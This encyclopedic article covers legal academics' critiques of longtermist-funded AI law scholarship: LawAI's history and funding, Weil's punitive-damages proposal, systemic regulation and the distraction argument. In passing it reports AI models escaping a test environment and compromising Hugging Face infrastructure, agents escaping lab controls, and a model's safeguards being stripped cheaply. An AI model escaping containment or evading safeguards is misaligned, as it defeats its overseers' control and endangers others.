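# Legal academics' critiques of longtermist-funded legal scholarship on AI

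## The organisations, funders and scholars in the dispute

Since about 2017, donors who worry about humanity's long-term future have paid lawyers and law professors to study how law could prevent disasters caused by artificial intelligence. The researchers ask, for example, who should pay when an AI system injures many people, whether a government may stop a company from training a dangerous model, and what treaties could do about an international AI race.

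Other legal academics object to this work. Some think that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and unsafe products. Some expect the proposed rules to protect the largest AI companies from competition. Others think the predictions are too speculative to base law on, or suspect that funders influence the research.

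### Four terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than live now if humanity survives, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could outweigh a large benefit to the present generation.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find, by evidence and reasoning, where money and work do the most good. Its members need not be longtermists, and many give to malaria charities. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism* by the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), who opposes both effective altruism and longtermism, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded effective altruism with poverty and factory farming as its first concerns, and longtermism grew out of it.

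An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, for example by a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. Catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers any risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity would survive it. An engineered pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe but would almost certainly not end humanity. A lawyer can want rules to prevent such a pandemic without holding any view about the distant future, so it is inaccurate to call everyone who works on catastrophic risk a "longtermist".

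### From a Harvard group to LawAI

The Legal Priorities Project, the best-known organisation in this field, started as an idea in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the autumn of 2018. Its founders, Christoph Winter, Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett, introduced it on the movement's online forum in August 2020 as a "new EA organization". Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided its first funding in two rounds, on the advice of Effective Giving, a donor-advisory group.

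The founders wanted to establish a new field, "legal priorities research", in which researchers would work out which problems legal scholars ought to study, given how much good they could do, and then study them. Longtermism shaped the ranking. The first list consisted of advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and institutional design. When a forum reader asked about nuclear war, the team answered that it looked for problems that were important, neglected and tractable, and that nuclear security might be less neglected than the rest. The Legal Priorities Project's research agenda, published in January 2021, no longer included climate change among the main areas and added space governance and animal law as candidates for later work.

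Through 2022 the Project promoted longtermism openly. It held a conference on longtermism and the law with the University of Hamburg, surveyed law professors about legal protection for future generations, and chose 35 students and graduates from 473 applicants for a week-long institute in Oxford. Most of the applicants had known little or nothing about longtermism, and recruiting such people was one of the institute's aims.

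Longtermism also affected how the Legal Priorities Project proposed to evaluate laws. Its report on 2022 set out a "Most Important Case Hypothesis", which holds that a law's net effect on society may depend mostly on how well it handles a few extremely important cases, and much less on how well it suits the average one. Someone who accepts this will judge a statute mainly by whether it changes the probability of some particular disaster. The Project planned to ask forecasters that question. It presented the hypothesis as an experiment that might fail.

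In the same report, published in May 2023, the Project explained that it had turned to AI partly because it now expected AI to transform society sooner than it had thought. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made lawmakers and legal academics more willing to take AI seriously, and researchers had begun to converge on measures such as safety evaluations. The Project expected diminishing returns from work on the general protection of future generations. Another reason was reputational, as the Project had found legal academics and policymakers less receptive to explicitly longtermist work after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among effective altruism's largest donors. The Project also shifted towards United States law because, if the AI systems it feared arrived soon, an American laboratory seemed most likely to build them.

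The Project changed its name to LawAI within a year. It was still issuing reports under the old name in late November 2023, judging by the posts collected in EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. By 7 February 2024 it was recruiting summer fellows as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". LawAI's current account of its origins, in its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, begins at Harvard Law School in 2019 and mentions neither the effective altruism group nor longtermism. It describes a search for the most useful areas of legal research that moved from pandemic preparedness and institutional design to AI.

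### What LawAI does now

LawAI has offices in Washington and in Cambridge, England, and its core staff grew from 20 to 28 during 2025. It spent $5.1 million that year, about 71% of it on staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It expected to increase its staff by another 50% in 2026.

One team works on American law and policy. In 2025 its lawyers briefed congressional staff on a proposal to temporarily stop states from regulating AI, and argued that the proposal conflicted with the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate may put into a budget bill. A second team is writing a commentary on the parts of the European Union's AI Act that govern general-purpose models. Winter, who directs LawAI, also advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The third team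 develops ideas that no legislature has yet taken up. Its main idea is law-following AI, which means AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions.

LawAI also consults for governments, academia and industry. O'Keefe, now its director of research, used to lead a policy team at OpenAI. At the end of 2022 he was one of two OpenAI employees on the Project's five-member board, and both had left it by September 2023.

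LawAI spends much of its remaining effort on training. It received 6,089 applications for its seasonal research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. Two of its former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more had accepted offers for 2026. The subjects it covers have changed with current events. In August 2026 it co-hosted a Washington event on AI agents that had escaped the controls of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (LawAI, 2026).

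### The money

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the most important grantmaker in this dispute. It has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to its website, as copied by the online database Longterm Wiki. Very little of that has gone to legal research.

Open Philanthropy's first large grant to a law school came before the Legal Priorities Project existed. In May 2017, it recommended $1,536,222 for the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) School of Law. Professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to hire two fellows for three years, publish papers and hold workshops on the governance of advanced AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law*.

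The Legal Priorities Project received much smaller sums. A general-support grant of $170,000 dates from June 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* quotes the funder's reason for it, which was to support strategic legal research "intended to reduce existential risks from artificial intelligence and biosecurity threats". Open Philanthropy recommended another $75,000 for the summer fellowship in law and AI. Most accounts date that grant to 2023, but Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a commercial compilation of tax filings, lists the payment under 2024.

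Two larger grants went to other recipients. In June 2025 the funder recommended $2,725,000 for work on AI governance and "legal alignment", the use of law to guide how AI systems behave, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's Governance of AI Lab, led by the law professor Noam Kolt (Longterm Wiki, *Hebrew University of Jerusalem*, 2026). The other grant, of $846,265, supports an organisation that builds up AI law as an academic field (Open Philanthropy, *The Vista Institute for AI Policy*). Together the five grants come to about $5.4 million over eight years. A think tank outside legal academia received more than twice as much in a single award of $11,510,081 over two years (Longterm Wiki, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*). More legal grants may follow, since Coefficient Giving closed another call for AI governance proposals in January 2026.

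LawAI's finances have grown much faster than the two named grants could explain. LawAI still files its tax returns as Legal Priorities Inc, and ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* gives the yearly figures.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 |
| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 |

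Donations made up 98% of LawAI's 2024 revenue, and it ended that year with about $6 million in net assets, nearly three times what it had spent. The donors of most of the money are not publicly named. Grantable lists $4,974,689 from the National Philanthropic Trust, which runs donor-advised funds. Donors pay into these funds and later recommend where the money should go, but the tax filing names the trust instead of the donor. Another $245,000 came through a similar fund at Vanguard Charitable. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, is listed only for the $75,000 fellowship grant. About $2.4 million of the 2024 donations is missing from the list.

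These filings therefore don't show how much of LawAI's present budget comes from longtermist donors. The early record is clearer, because the Legal Priorities Project acknowledged in its report on 2022 that it had relied primarily on large grantmakers in the effective altruism community and wanted more varied sources. Donor advisers have since helped to widen the pool of donors. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommends the organisation to its members in *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, arguing that lawmakers lack the legal expertise to draft sound AI rules.

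### Employees, grant-holders and everyone else

Critics sometimes write as if one set of donors stood behind all legal work on AI catastrophe. The ties vary a good deal.

LawAI's own researchers, including O'Keefe, Matthijs Maas, Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock, are the clearest case, since donors pay their salaries. LawAI has also begun to fund people who intend to become law professors in the United States, through an *Academic Fellowship* that pays $130,000 a year for two years. It chooses fellows partly for how well their interests fit its own, and promises them freedom over topics and conclusions once they arrive.

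Professors with grants are employed by universities and raise outside money for particular projects, which pays for expenses such as junior researchers and events. Kolt is the leading example today, as Parson and Re were in 2017.

Some professors are more loosely connected to LawAI, holding a title there while working elsewhere. Peter Salib of the University of Houston and Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota are visiting senior fellows. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who studies how liability law could reduce catastrophic AI risk, is a non-resident senior fellow. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil*, he also joined the board of that advocacy group in January 2025. Yonathan Arbel, Chinmayi Sharma, Kevin Frazier and Kolt are among the research affiliates. Such a title shows a working relationship, but not whether the holder was paid or how much.

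Some scholars with no visible tie reach similar conclusions. The clearest example is Richard Posner, the American judge and legal scholar, whose 2004 book on catastrophe appeared long before any of these grants. Recent cases are harder to classify. In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Eight law professors later published a research agenda, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues 2024), which announced a new Center for Law & AI Risk and invited other academics to join. LawAI's report for 2025 lists six of the eight as fellows or affiliates. The other two, Ryan Copus of the University of Missouri-Kansas City and Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, had also joined an effort that began at a safety organisation's workshop.

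Prizes and co-authorship also make it harder to separate funded from unfunded scholars. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project offered between $2,500 and $30,000 for papers on how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic risks, and two established law professors, Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, shared second place. Outside judges read anonymised entries, and the Project's staff took no part in reviewing them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and others, 2026) has many co-authors, including O'Keefe as well as university academics such as Noah Feldman and Gillian Hadfield. Calling a scholar "unfunded" in this field therefore means little more than that no post or grant is on public record.

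### The critics

Critics in the law schools fall into three groups, and they want different things.

Technology-law scholars study privacy, platforms, algorithms, robotics and related regulation. Many came to AI through systems already in use, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises faces for the police. Their main worry is that legislators have limited time, and hearings on extinction leave less of it for those systems.

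Critical legal scholars study how law creates and protects unequal power. They include the law and political economy school, whose members examine how legal rules determine who gains from a market. Critical legal scholars scrutinise the AI companies and the donors most closely, and ask who benefits when wealthy companies and philanthropists help define the dangers of AI.

Market-minded law professors want regulators to hold back because they think lawmakers may act too early and on thin evidence, slowing down useful technology and shutting out small firms. They also distrust licensing, which requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. Critical legal scholars generally want stronger public control over the large companies, though many of them distrust licensing too.

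The other side also raises some of these concerns. Arbel and colleagues listed among their open questions whether safety rules would raise barriers to entry, and how to avoid regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the industry it is meant to control. They also counted mass surveillance and manipulation among the dangers of AI. LawAI names critical legal studies and conservative legal thought among the approaches it would welcome from its academic fellows.

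Legal academics who publish criticism seldom name the Legal Priorities Project, LawAI or the grants described above. They usually criticise talk of extinction in general, or a particular proposal such as licensing. John Bliss, a law professor who did study the Project's community, also held a one-year fellowship there. Critics outside the law schools also address broader subjects. Crary criticises longtermism and the philanthropy behind it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the work of a civil-society group, finds "gaps and weaknesses" in longtermism and effective altruism as applied to AI, but accepts that long-term risks deserve attention.

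A general objection counts against LawAI's work only where it applies to the particular piece of work. The Project's 2022 programme measured laws by their effect on existential risk, so an attack on predictions of extinction bears directly on it. The same attack is much less relevant to a memo about Senate budget procedure, which would be right or wrong whatever the chance of extinction. An objection to the source of the money, if it succeeds, applies to both.

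## The legal case for preparing for catastrophic AI risk

Richard Posner made much of the case for preparing for catastrophic risks in 2004, when he was a federal appeals judge in Chicago, but he barely discussed AI. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* covered four dangers that could, at worst, end civilisation: asteroid strikes, climate change, bioterrorism and a runaway reaction started by a particle accelerator. Posner weighed the cost of prevention against the possible losses and concluded that all four deserved more effort. Peter (2005), a stock-market speculator, praised the argument in a blog review but regretted that Posner had given AI so little attention.

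Posner (2008) returned to the subject in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, after the Indian Ocean tsunami and the flooding of New Orleans. He wrote that policymakers pay too little attention to disasters that would cause enormous losses but are very unlikely or of unknown likelihood. Policymakers knew the odds in New Orleans, where Army engineers had put the yearly chance of such a flood at 0.33%, or almost 10% over thirty years. But the chance is only about 1.3% over a single four-year term, so an official always has a reason to leave the levees to a successor.

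In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner criticized his own profession, writing that the law was making "little contribution" to controlling these dangers. He wanted more lawyers and judges who were comfortable with scientific questions, and he suspected lawyers of making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much counter-terrorism measures harm civil liberties. His proposals included a "Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response" and limits on foreigners' advanced study of science in the United States. The book-review site Complete Review found several of his suggestions sensible but considered the limits on foreign students contentious.

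Edward Parson reviewed Posner's book in *The Big One* (2007), a decade before he received Open Philanthropy's grant at UCLA. He agreed that each of the four dangers merited more thought and effort, but doubted that Posner had found one consistent method for showing it, since the argument for each danger depended on points specific to that danger. If Parson was right, lawyers cannot simply apply Posner's conclusion to AI, and have to make the case from facts about AI and the law that would apply to it.

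### The 2021 research agenda

The Legal Priorities Project tried to list the legal questions that such a case would raise. In *Legal priorities research* (2021), Winter and his co-authors asked how legal scholars could best improve the chance of "a flourishing and long-lasting future of humanity". Winter told the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) that ranking research topics did not in itself require longtermism. Scholars with other values could rank topics differently, he said, but should be open about the assumptions behind their ranking.

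The agenda's chapter on AI reported "surprisingly little legal research" on the technology's long-term implications. A footnote listed eight exceptions, seven of them written or co-written by Cullen O'Keefe or Matthijs Maas, both now at LawAI. The chapter sorted the dangers into accidents, in which a system causes unintended harm; misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm; and structural risks, in which AI makes the surrounding situation more dangerous, for instance by speeding up an arms race.

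Most of the chapter consists of questions. Winter and his co-authors asked whether AI safety needs new regulatory bodies, and whether European rules would spread to other countries or whether governments would compete to offer the weakest rules. They asked whether existing criminal law already punishes people who raise the risk of an existential accident, and cited the German offence of exposing a person to mortal danger by leaving them helpless as a possible example. They also asked whether stronger supervision of AI would violate civil liberties, and were more cautious about this than Posner.

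The agenda found readers outside effective altruism. In November 2023, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a webinar on AI and biology. The National Academies' briefing packet, *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), reprinted the agenda's introduction and its chapters on AI and synthetic biology.

### Late courts and bankrupt companies

Someone injured by a careless company can usually sue it under tort law, the body of law that decides when one person must compensate another for harm. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful. Catastrophic-risk legal scholars think tort law stops working when the possible harm is large enough.

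One difficulty is that courts mostly act after an injury. They can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, but a plaintiff in a US federal court must show that the injury is imminent, which is hard to do for an accident that has never happened. Legislators also tend to learn from disasters. Congress tightened American drug law in 1938, the year after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. Bliss, in *Existential Advocacy* (2024), pointed out that nobody can learn in this way from extinction, because by definition humanity has no experience of it and would not survive a single failure. Local law gives little protection either, since an existential catastrophe that began in one country would destroy people in all the others.

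*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) gave more ordinary reasons for doubting that lawsuits and fines would be enough. Courts are likely to be short of time and money. Victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular wrongdoer, and even when they can, enforcement may be slow and the penalty too small to deter anyone. These problems apply to a biased hiring system as much as to a catastrophe.

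Gabriel Weil of Touro University described in an essay for the magazine Noema how bankruptcy weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits as the harm grows. If an AI system killed a million people, any realistic award of compensation would use up the developer's insurance and bankrupt it. The company would lose nothing more if the death toll doubled, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to prevent the larger disaster. Its shareholders can lose only what they invested. In the extreme case of extinction, no claimant, court or defendant would be left.

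### Living people and future people

Most of the legal case for preparing for catastrophic AI risk has little to do with longtermism. A company that cannot pay its victims and a court that acts too late both fail living people. Even extinction would first of all kill the roughly eight billion people alive today.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin offered several reasons for avoiding extinction, some of which require the reader to accept more than others. The simplest is the number of deaths, which they compared to the toll of the entire Covid-19 pandemic repeated every hour until nobody remained. They also argued that people's lives have lasting significance partly because they contribute to a human story that continues after them, which is still a claim about the value of present lives. They came close to longtermism only when they added that extinction would cut off "all the good that humanity might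 someday do."

Longtermism makes a difference when lawyers compare disasters. If only living people count, a disaster that kills everyone is slightly worse than one that kills 99% of them. A longtermist thinks it enormously worse, because it leaves no survivors to rebuild, and may therefore want to put a far larger share of legal effort into preventing extinction than a lawyer concerned only with the living would.

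Some of the 2021 agenda also makes little sense without concern for the far future. One section covers "suffering risks", meaning outcomes with suffering on an astronomical scale. In one scenario, people build a very powerful AI system to create as many happy minds as possible, but the system gets the goal slightly wrong and fills the future with depressed or anxious minds, almost none of which need belong to anyone alive today.

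### A survey of legal academics

Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter surveyed more than 500 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world to find out whether other lawyers share this concern for distant generations. They separately surveyed more than 1,000 American adults, and summarised both studies in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022).

Participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups, and then how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people in the near and far future, animals, the environment and AI systems. Participants in both samples wanted the law to protect people in the far future about two and a half to three times as much as they thought it did. The gap between perceived and desired protection was wider for far-future people than for any other group.

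Martínez and Winter also asked the academics whether law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the future. 74.5% agreed for the period at least 100 years from now, and 40.9% agreed for the period at least 1,000 years from now, which was still more than the share who disagreed. Answers were similar between liberals and conservatives, between men and women, and across age groups. Martínez and Winter concluded that legal longtermism was "common sense" and even "a democratic mandate".

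The answers don't support such a strong conclusion. Participants could ask for more protection for one group without taking any from another, whereas longtermism is about what to put first when resources are limited. Participants also wanted far-future people to have only about as much protection as they thought living people already had. Somebody who cares mainly about climate change could have given the same ratings. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations* used the results to discuss legal action on climate. Martínez and Winter cited other research which found that roughly a third of the world's constitutions mention future generations, but most of these do so in connection with the environment.

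Martínez and Winter helped found the Legal Priorities Project and were still on its staff and board in 2022. The Project published the academic survey as the first paper in its working-paper series. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter 2023) continued the work for an Oxford University Press collection of essays on longtermism. Martínez and Winter had an obvious interest in a favourable result. They also printed the wording of their main questions, so readers can see how little the participants had to give up.

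### Weil's punitive damages

Weil's proposal would make AI companies pay for catastrophic risk while they are still solvent and the people they might harm are still alive. His main field was climate law, according to the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

Weil would begin with strict liability, which lets an injured person recover compensation without proving that the defendant was careless. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks for other people even when done carefully. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a tiger. Weil thinks developing frontier models, the AI models at or near the limit of current capability, is abnormally dangerous too. Without strict liability, a developer could avoid paying whenever the victim could not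 show what a careful company would have done differently.

Strict liability does not solve the problem of bankruptcy, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposed punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation. These would "pull forward" the expected liability for disasters too large to compensate. When a smaller accident reveals that a company had been risking such a disaster, the company would pay for that risk as well as for the accident.

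This example uses invented figures to show how the sum might work. A company with $10 billion in assets and insurance is about to release an AI system that could cause either of two disasters.

| Invented figures | Smaller accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per release | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Harm if it happens | $100 million | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm (chance × harm) | $1 million | $10 million |
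| Most the company could pay | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Expected payment under ordinary liability | $1 million | $10,000 |

The release creates $11 million of expected harm, but the company expects to pay only $1.01 million of it. Suppose a $3 million safety measure would halve both risks. It would prevent $5.5 million of expected harm, so it is well worth its cost. But the company would save only about $500,000 in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to buy the measure.

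Weil's approach would recover the missing $9.99 million. The court multiplies that amount by 100 because the smaller accident happens in only one release out of 100. After a smaller accident, the company owes $100 million in compensation and $999 million in punitive damages, which it can afford. Its expected payments are now $11 million per release, equal to the expected harm. The safety measure costs $3 million and saves the company $5.5 million, so a company that cares only about profit will buy it.

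Smaller accidents have begun to happen. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ordinary damages for such an incident would cover the injured company's losses. Under Weil's rule, a court would also consider what larger disaster the same failure might have caused and how likely that disaster was.

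The main legal obstacle is that American law restricts punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil's would have to apply to companies that were neither malicious nor reckless. The Constitution also limits them. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. The hypothetical award is about ten times the compensation, and it would be about a hundred times if the catastrophe had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuring people outside the case, and most of the people a catastrophe would threaten are outside it.

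In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged that his plan does not fit existing law, which greatly limits punitive damages, and wrote that they should become more widely available. He called his proposals "much more controversial" than his account of current law, but said that most objectors doubted either the catastrophic risk or the political prospects. His call for change is a fair answer to objections based on ordinary tort rules, which state courts and legislatures can change, but a weaker answer to those based on constitutional limits, which no statute can remove. Supporters would have to persuade judges that those limits leave room for an award based on potential harm, which the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed courts to consider.

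Companies might also respond by preventing only the smaller accident. In the example, a cheap software patch might prevent that accident but do nothing about the catastrophe. Installing it would cut a company's expected payments from $11 million to $10,000, but would cut the expected harm only to $10 million. It would also remove the warning that the smaller accident would have given. Weil acknowledged this danger in an online discussion. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A company would then pay little or nothing extra for an accident that a narrow patch could have prevented, and a great deal extra for one that revealed a general failure of control.

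That correction removes the bad incentive, but courts would have to estimate how closely two risks are correlated when one of the harms has never occurred. No damages award would account for a catastrophe that no smaller accident resembles. Extinction is also a problem, even if courts count only living people. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of that would raise the punitive award in the example to about $8 trillion, which no company could pay. The method works best for disasters that are larger than the harms in ordinary lawsuits but fall short of extinction.

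Weil's current version adds compulsory insurance, whose requirements rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a notice from Harvard College (2026) for his February 2026 talk. Insurance would raise the amount a company could pay and give insurers a reason to inspect the company before anything went wrong.

Other scholars who take catastrophic risk seriously would rely less on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper administrative regulation exists. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. A regulator has to know which precautions to require, whereas liability leaves the company to find them, and the company usually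 knows its own system better.

### Systemic regulation

The law professors Yonathan Arbel (Alabama), Matthew Tokson (Utah) and Albert Lin (University of California, Davis) saw lawsuits as secondary. They valued litigation as an early warning of dangerous products and a source of compensation, but thought government must also examine AI systems before anyone is hurt.

The three professors used "systemic" regulation to mean regulating AI as a technology, starting with research and development. Governments more often regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and an IBM representative had urged Congress to go no further. The professors called regulating only particular uses short-sighted.

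Part of Arbel, Tokson and Lin's argument is that AI systems are hard to control once their developers publish them. They described an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards against dangerous requests from a language model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. They conceded that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But anyone can copy a published model, alter it and run it on their own computer, so to enforce a law against particular uses, the authorities would have to find every such person. It is easier to supervise the few organisations that train the models.

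They also argued that there are too many possible harms to pass a separate law for each. Congress could pass statutes on discrimination, fraud and privacy and still leave gaps. New capabilities sometimes surprise even the developers, so legislators cannot list every danger in advance. A regulator with authority over the whole process could deal with a harm that nobody foresaw when the law passed.

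The regulator would look at a system's design, objectives, training, testing and release. An accident at OpenAI illustrates why the professors included training. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward used to train a language model, so the model learned to produce what human reviewers had rated worst. Reviewers had given very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and soon the model produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the error only when it had finished. Nobody was injured, so there was nothing to sue over. Arbel, Tokson and Lin thought that regulators should treat such an event as a major accident, because the same mistake in a much more capable system might be impossible to correct.

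They wanted several overlapping measures, so that the failure of one would not be fatal. A government could require companies to get permission before building a new system or putting an old one to a new use. It could make them spend money on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It could also restrict or ban especially risky projects, such as systems that improve themselves. Public registers of developers would help officials see who was building what. Such registers already exist in medicine, where the US government's database of clinical trials holds about 454,000 studies from more than 200 countries.

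They answered the objection that other countries would overtake a cautious United States by arguing that China and the European Union had so far regulated AI more actively than the United States had. They also cited treaties on biological weapons and the ozone layer as evidence that rival states can cooperate. Their case for acting under uncertainty rests on a form of the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators may act against a grave threat before the harm is proved.

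The plan's main legal weakness is the lack of a workable standard for granting permits. A statute that requires permission must give officials a standard to apply, and courts will ask whether they applied it fairly. Yet Arbel, Tokson and Lin themselves described alignment as a problem "with no known solution". Requiring proof that a powerful system was aligned would therefore amount to a ban, because no honest applicant could supply it. An unsafe system might pass if developers only had to follow current best practice. The technology could also change before the rules did. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a Harvard law journal article against statutes aimed at particular technologies, holds that however fast technology moves, "the law must not chase it".

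The three professors had a partial answer. They offered principles, leaving the drafting of a statute for later, and said regulation didn't have to mean prohibition. A regulator could allow valuable, low-risk uses and hold back dangerous ones, asking for different evidence in each case. Broad authority over AI would also save legislators from writing a new statute for each new capability. But it would give officials more discretion, and the less anyone knows about measuring safety, the more the outcome of an application depends on which officials judge it.

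## Does attention to extinction draw attention from present harms?

Some legal academics think that merely talking about extinction, which they consider speculative, leaves less attention for the injuries AI causes now, because people and institutions can attend to only so much. This objection is often called the distraction argument. A licensing system or a new liability rule aimed at AI catastrophe would also take up time that legislators could spend on discrimination, fraud or unsafe products.

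### Calo's essay

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who specialises in AI, made the argument in a 2023 essay for the online magazine Undark. He was responding to a one-sentence statement published that May by the Center for AI Safety, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and also mentioned pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included technology executives, a member of Congress and many AI scientists. Calo counted some of them as friends or mentors and thought most were sincere, but he expected a public fixation on extinction to help the industry and harm everybody else.

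Calo worried about public priorities. Today's AI makes mistakes, invents facts, reproduces discrimination, helps governments and companies watch people, displaces workers and uses a lot of energy. Dealing with these problems takes staff and money, but investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off people who worked on privacy, security and ethics. Warning about extinction requires very little of a company. Calo predicted that action to prevent extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to computer science labs "willing to speak the language of longtermism".

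He also thought the warnings raised the standing of AI developers. He wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing" because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, and the people building it must be doing important work. Businesses, government agencies and schools that hear this may fear being left behind if they don't adopt AI.

Governments may have the same fear about China, and Calo thought this would lead to weaker rules. If AI is that powerful, American policymakers might decide that investing too little or regulating too much would put the country dangerously behind. Calo found it telling that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had signed the statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if the European Union's rules became too burdensome.

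Calo anticipated the objection that society could deal with both kinds of risk. He agreed that it could in theory, but answered that money and attention are finite in practice and that the Center for AI Safety had itself used the word "priority".

The essay doesn't name the Legal Priorities Project or any other funded legal organisation. But it is connected to the field, since the Center for AI Safety also hosted the workshop that preceded Arbel and colleagues' research agenda. The white papers and workshops Calo describes also resemble much of what the Legal Priorities Project was producing at the time. His prediction of easy rules fits the legal proposals less well, because Weil's punitive damages, or the permits that Arbel, Tokson and Lin proposed, would cost a developer far more than a workshop.

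Calo's conclusion depends heavily on his view that the risk of extinction is low. He saw "no obvious path" from the machine learning models of 2023 to an AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. If he was right, almost any attention to extinction is wasted. Someone who thinks the risk is substantial could accept his argument about finite attention and conclude that present harms draw attention away from extinction.

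### Other critics

Calo had held a version of this view since at least 2016, when he and the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in Nature that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from systems already in use. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, has also complained about regulating abstract risks before demonstrated harms.

Nature's editors took a similar position in a June 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They argued that such talk encourages countries to race to develop AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of risks and regulation.

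In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), published in a journal of medical ethics, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argued that attention to extinction draws attention from present harms. They named effective altruism, longtermism and Open Philanthropy, but not Open Philanthropy's legal grants. They argued that people give extinction more weight than the evidence supports because it makes good headlines. They also saw a conflict of interest when companies that profit from AI lead the public debate about its ethics. Still, they recommended taking extinction seriously alongside other risks and present harms.

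More recent critics have restated the argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power need "immediate governance", while predictions of catastrophe still lacked evidence. Part of its case was that nobody had yet observed AI systems improving themselves or strategically pursuing their own goals. That premise has become harder to defend since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

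### A philosophical reply

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the distraction argument as premises and a conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of them are academic philosophers, but Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models.

As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, critics claim that talk of extinction has four effects and infer that these distract from present harms. Such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract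 anyone.

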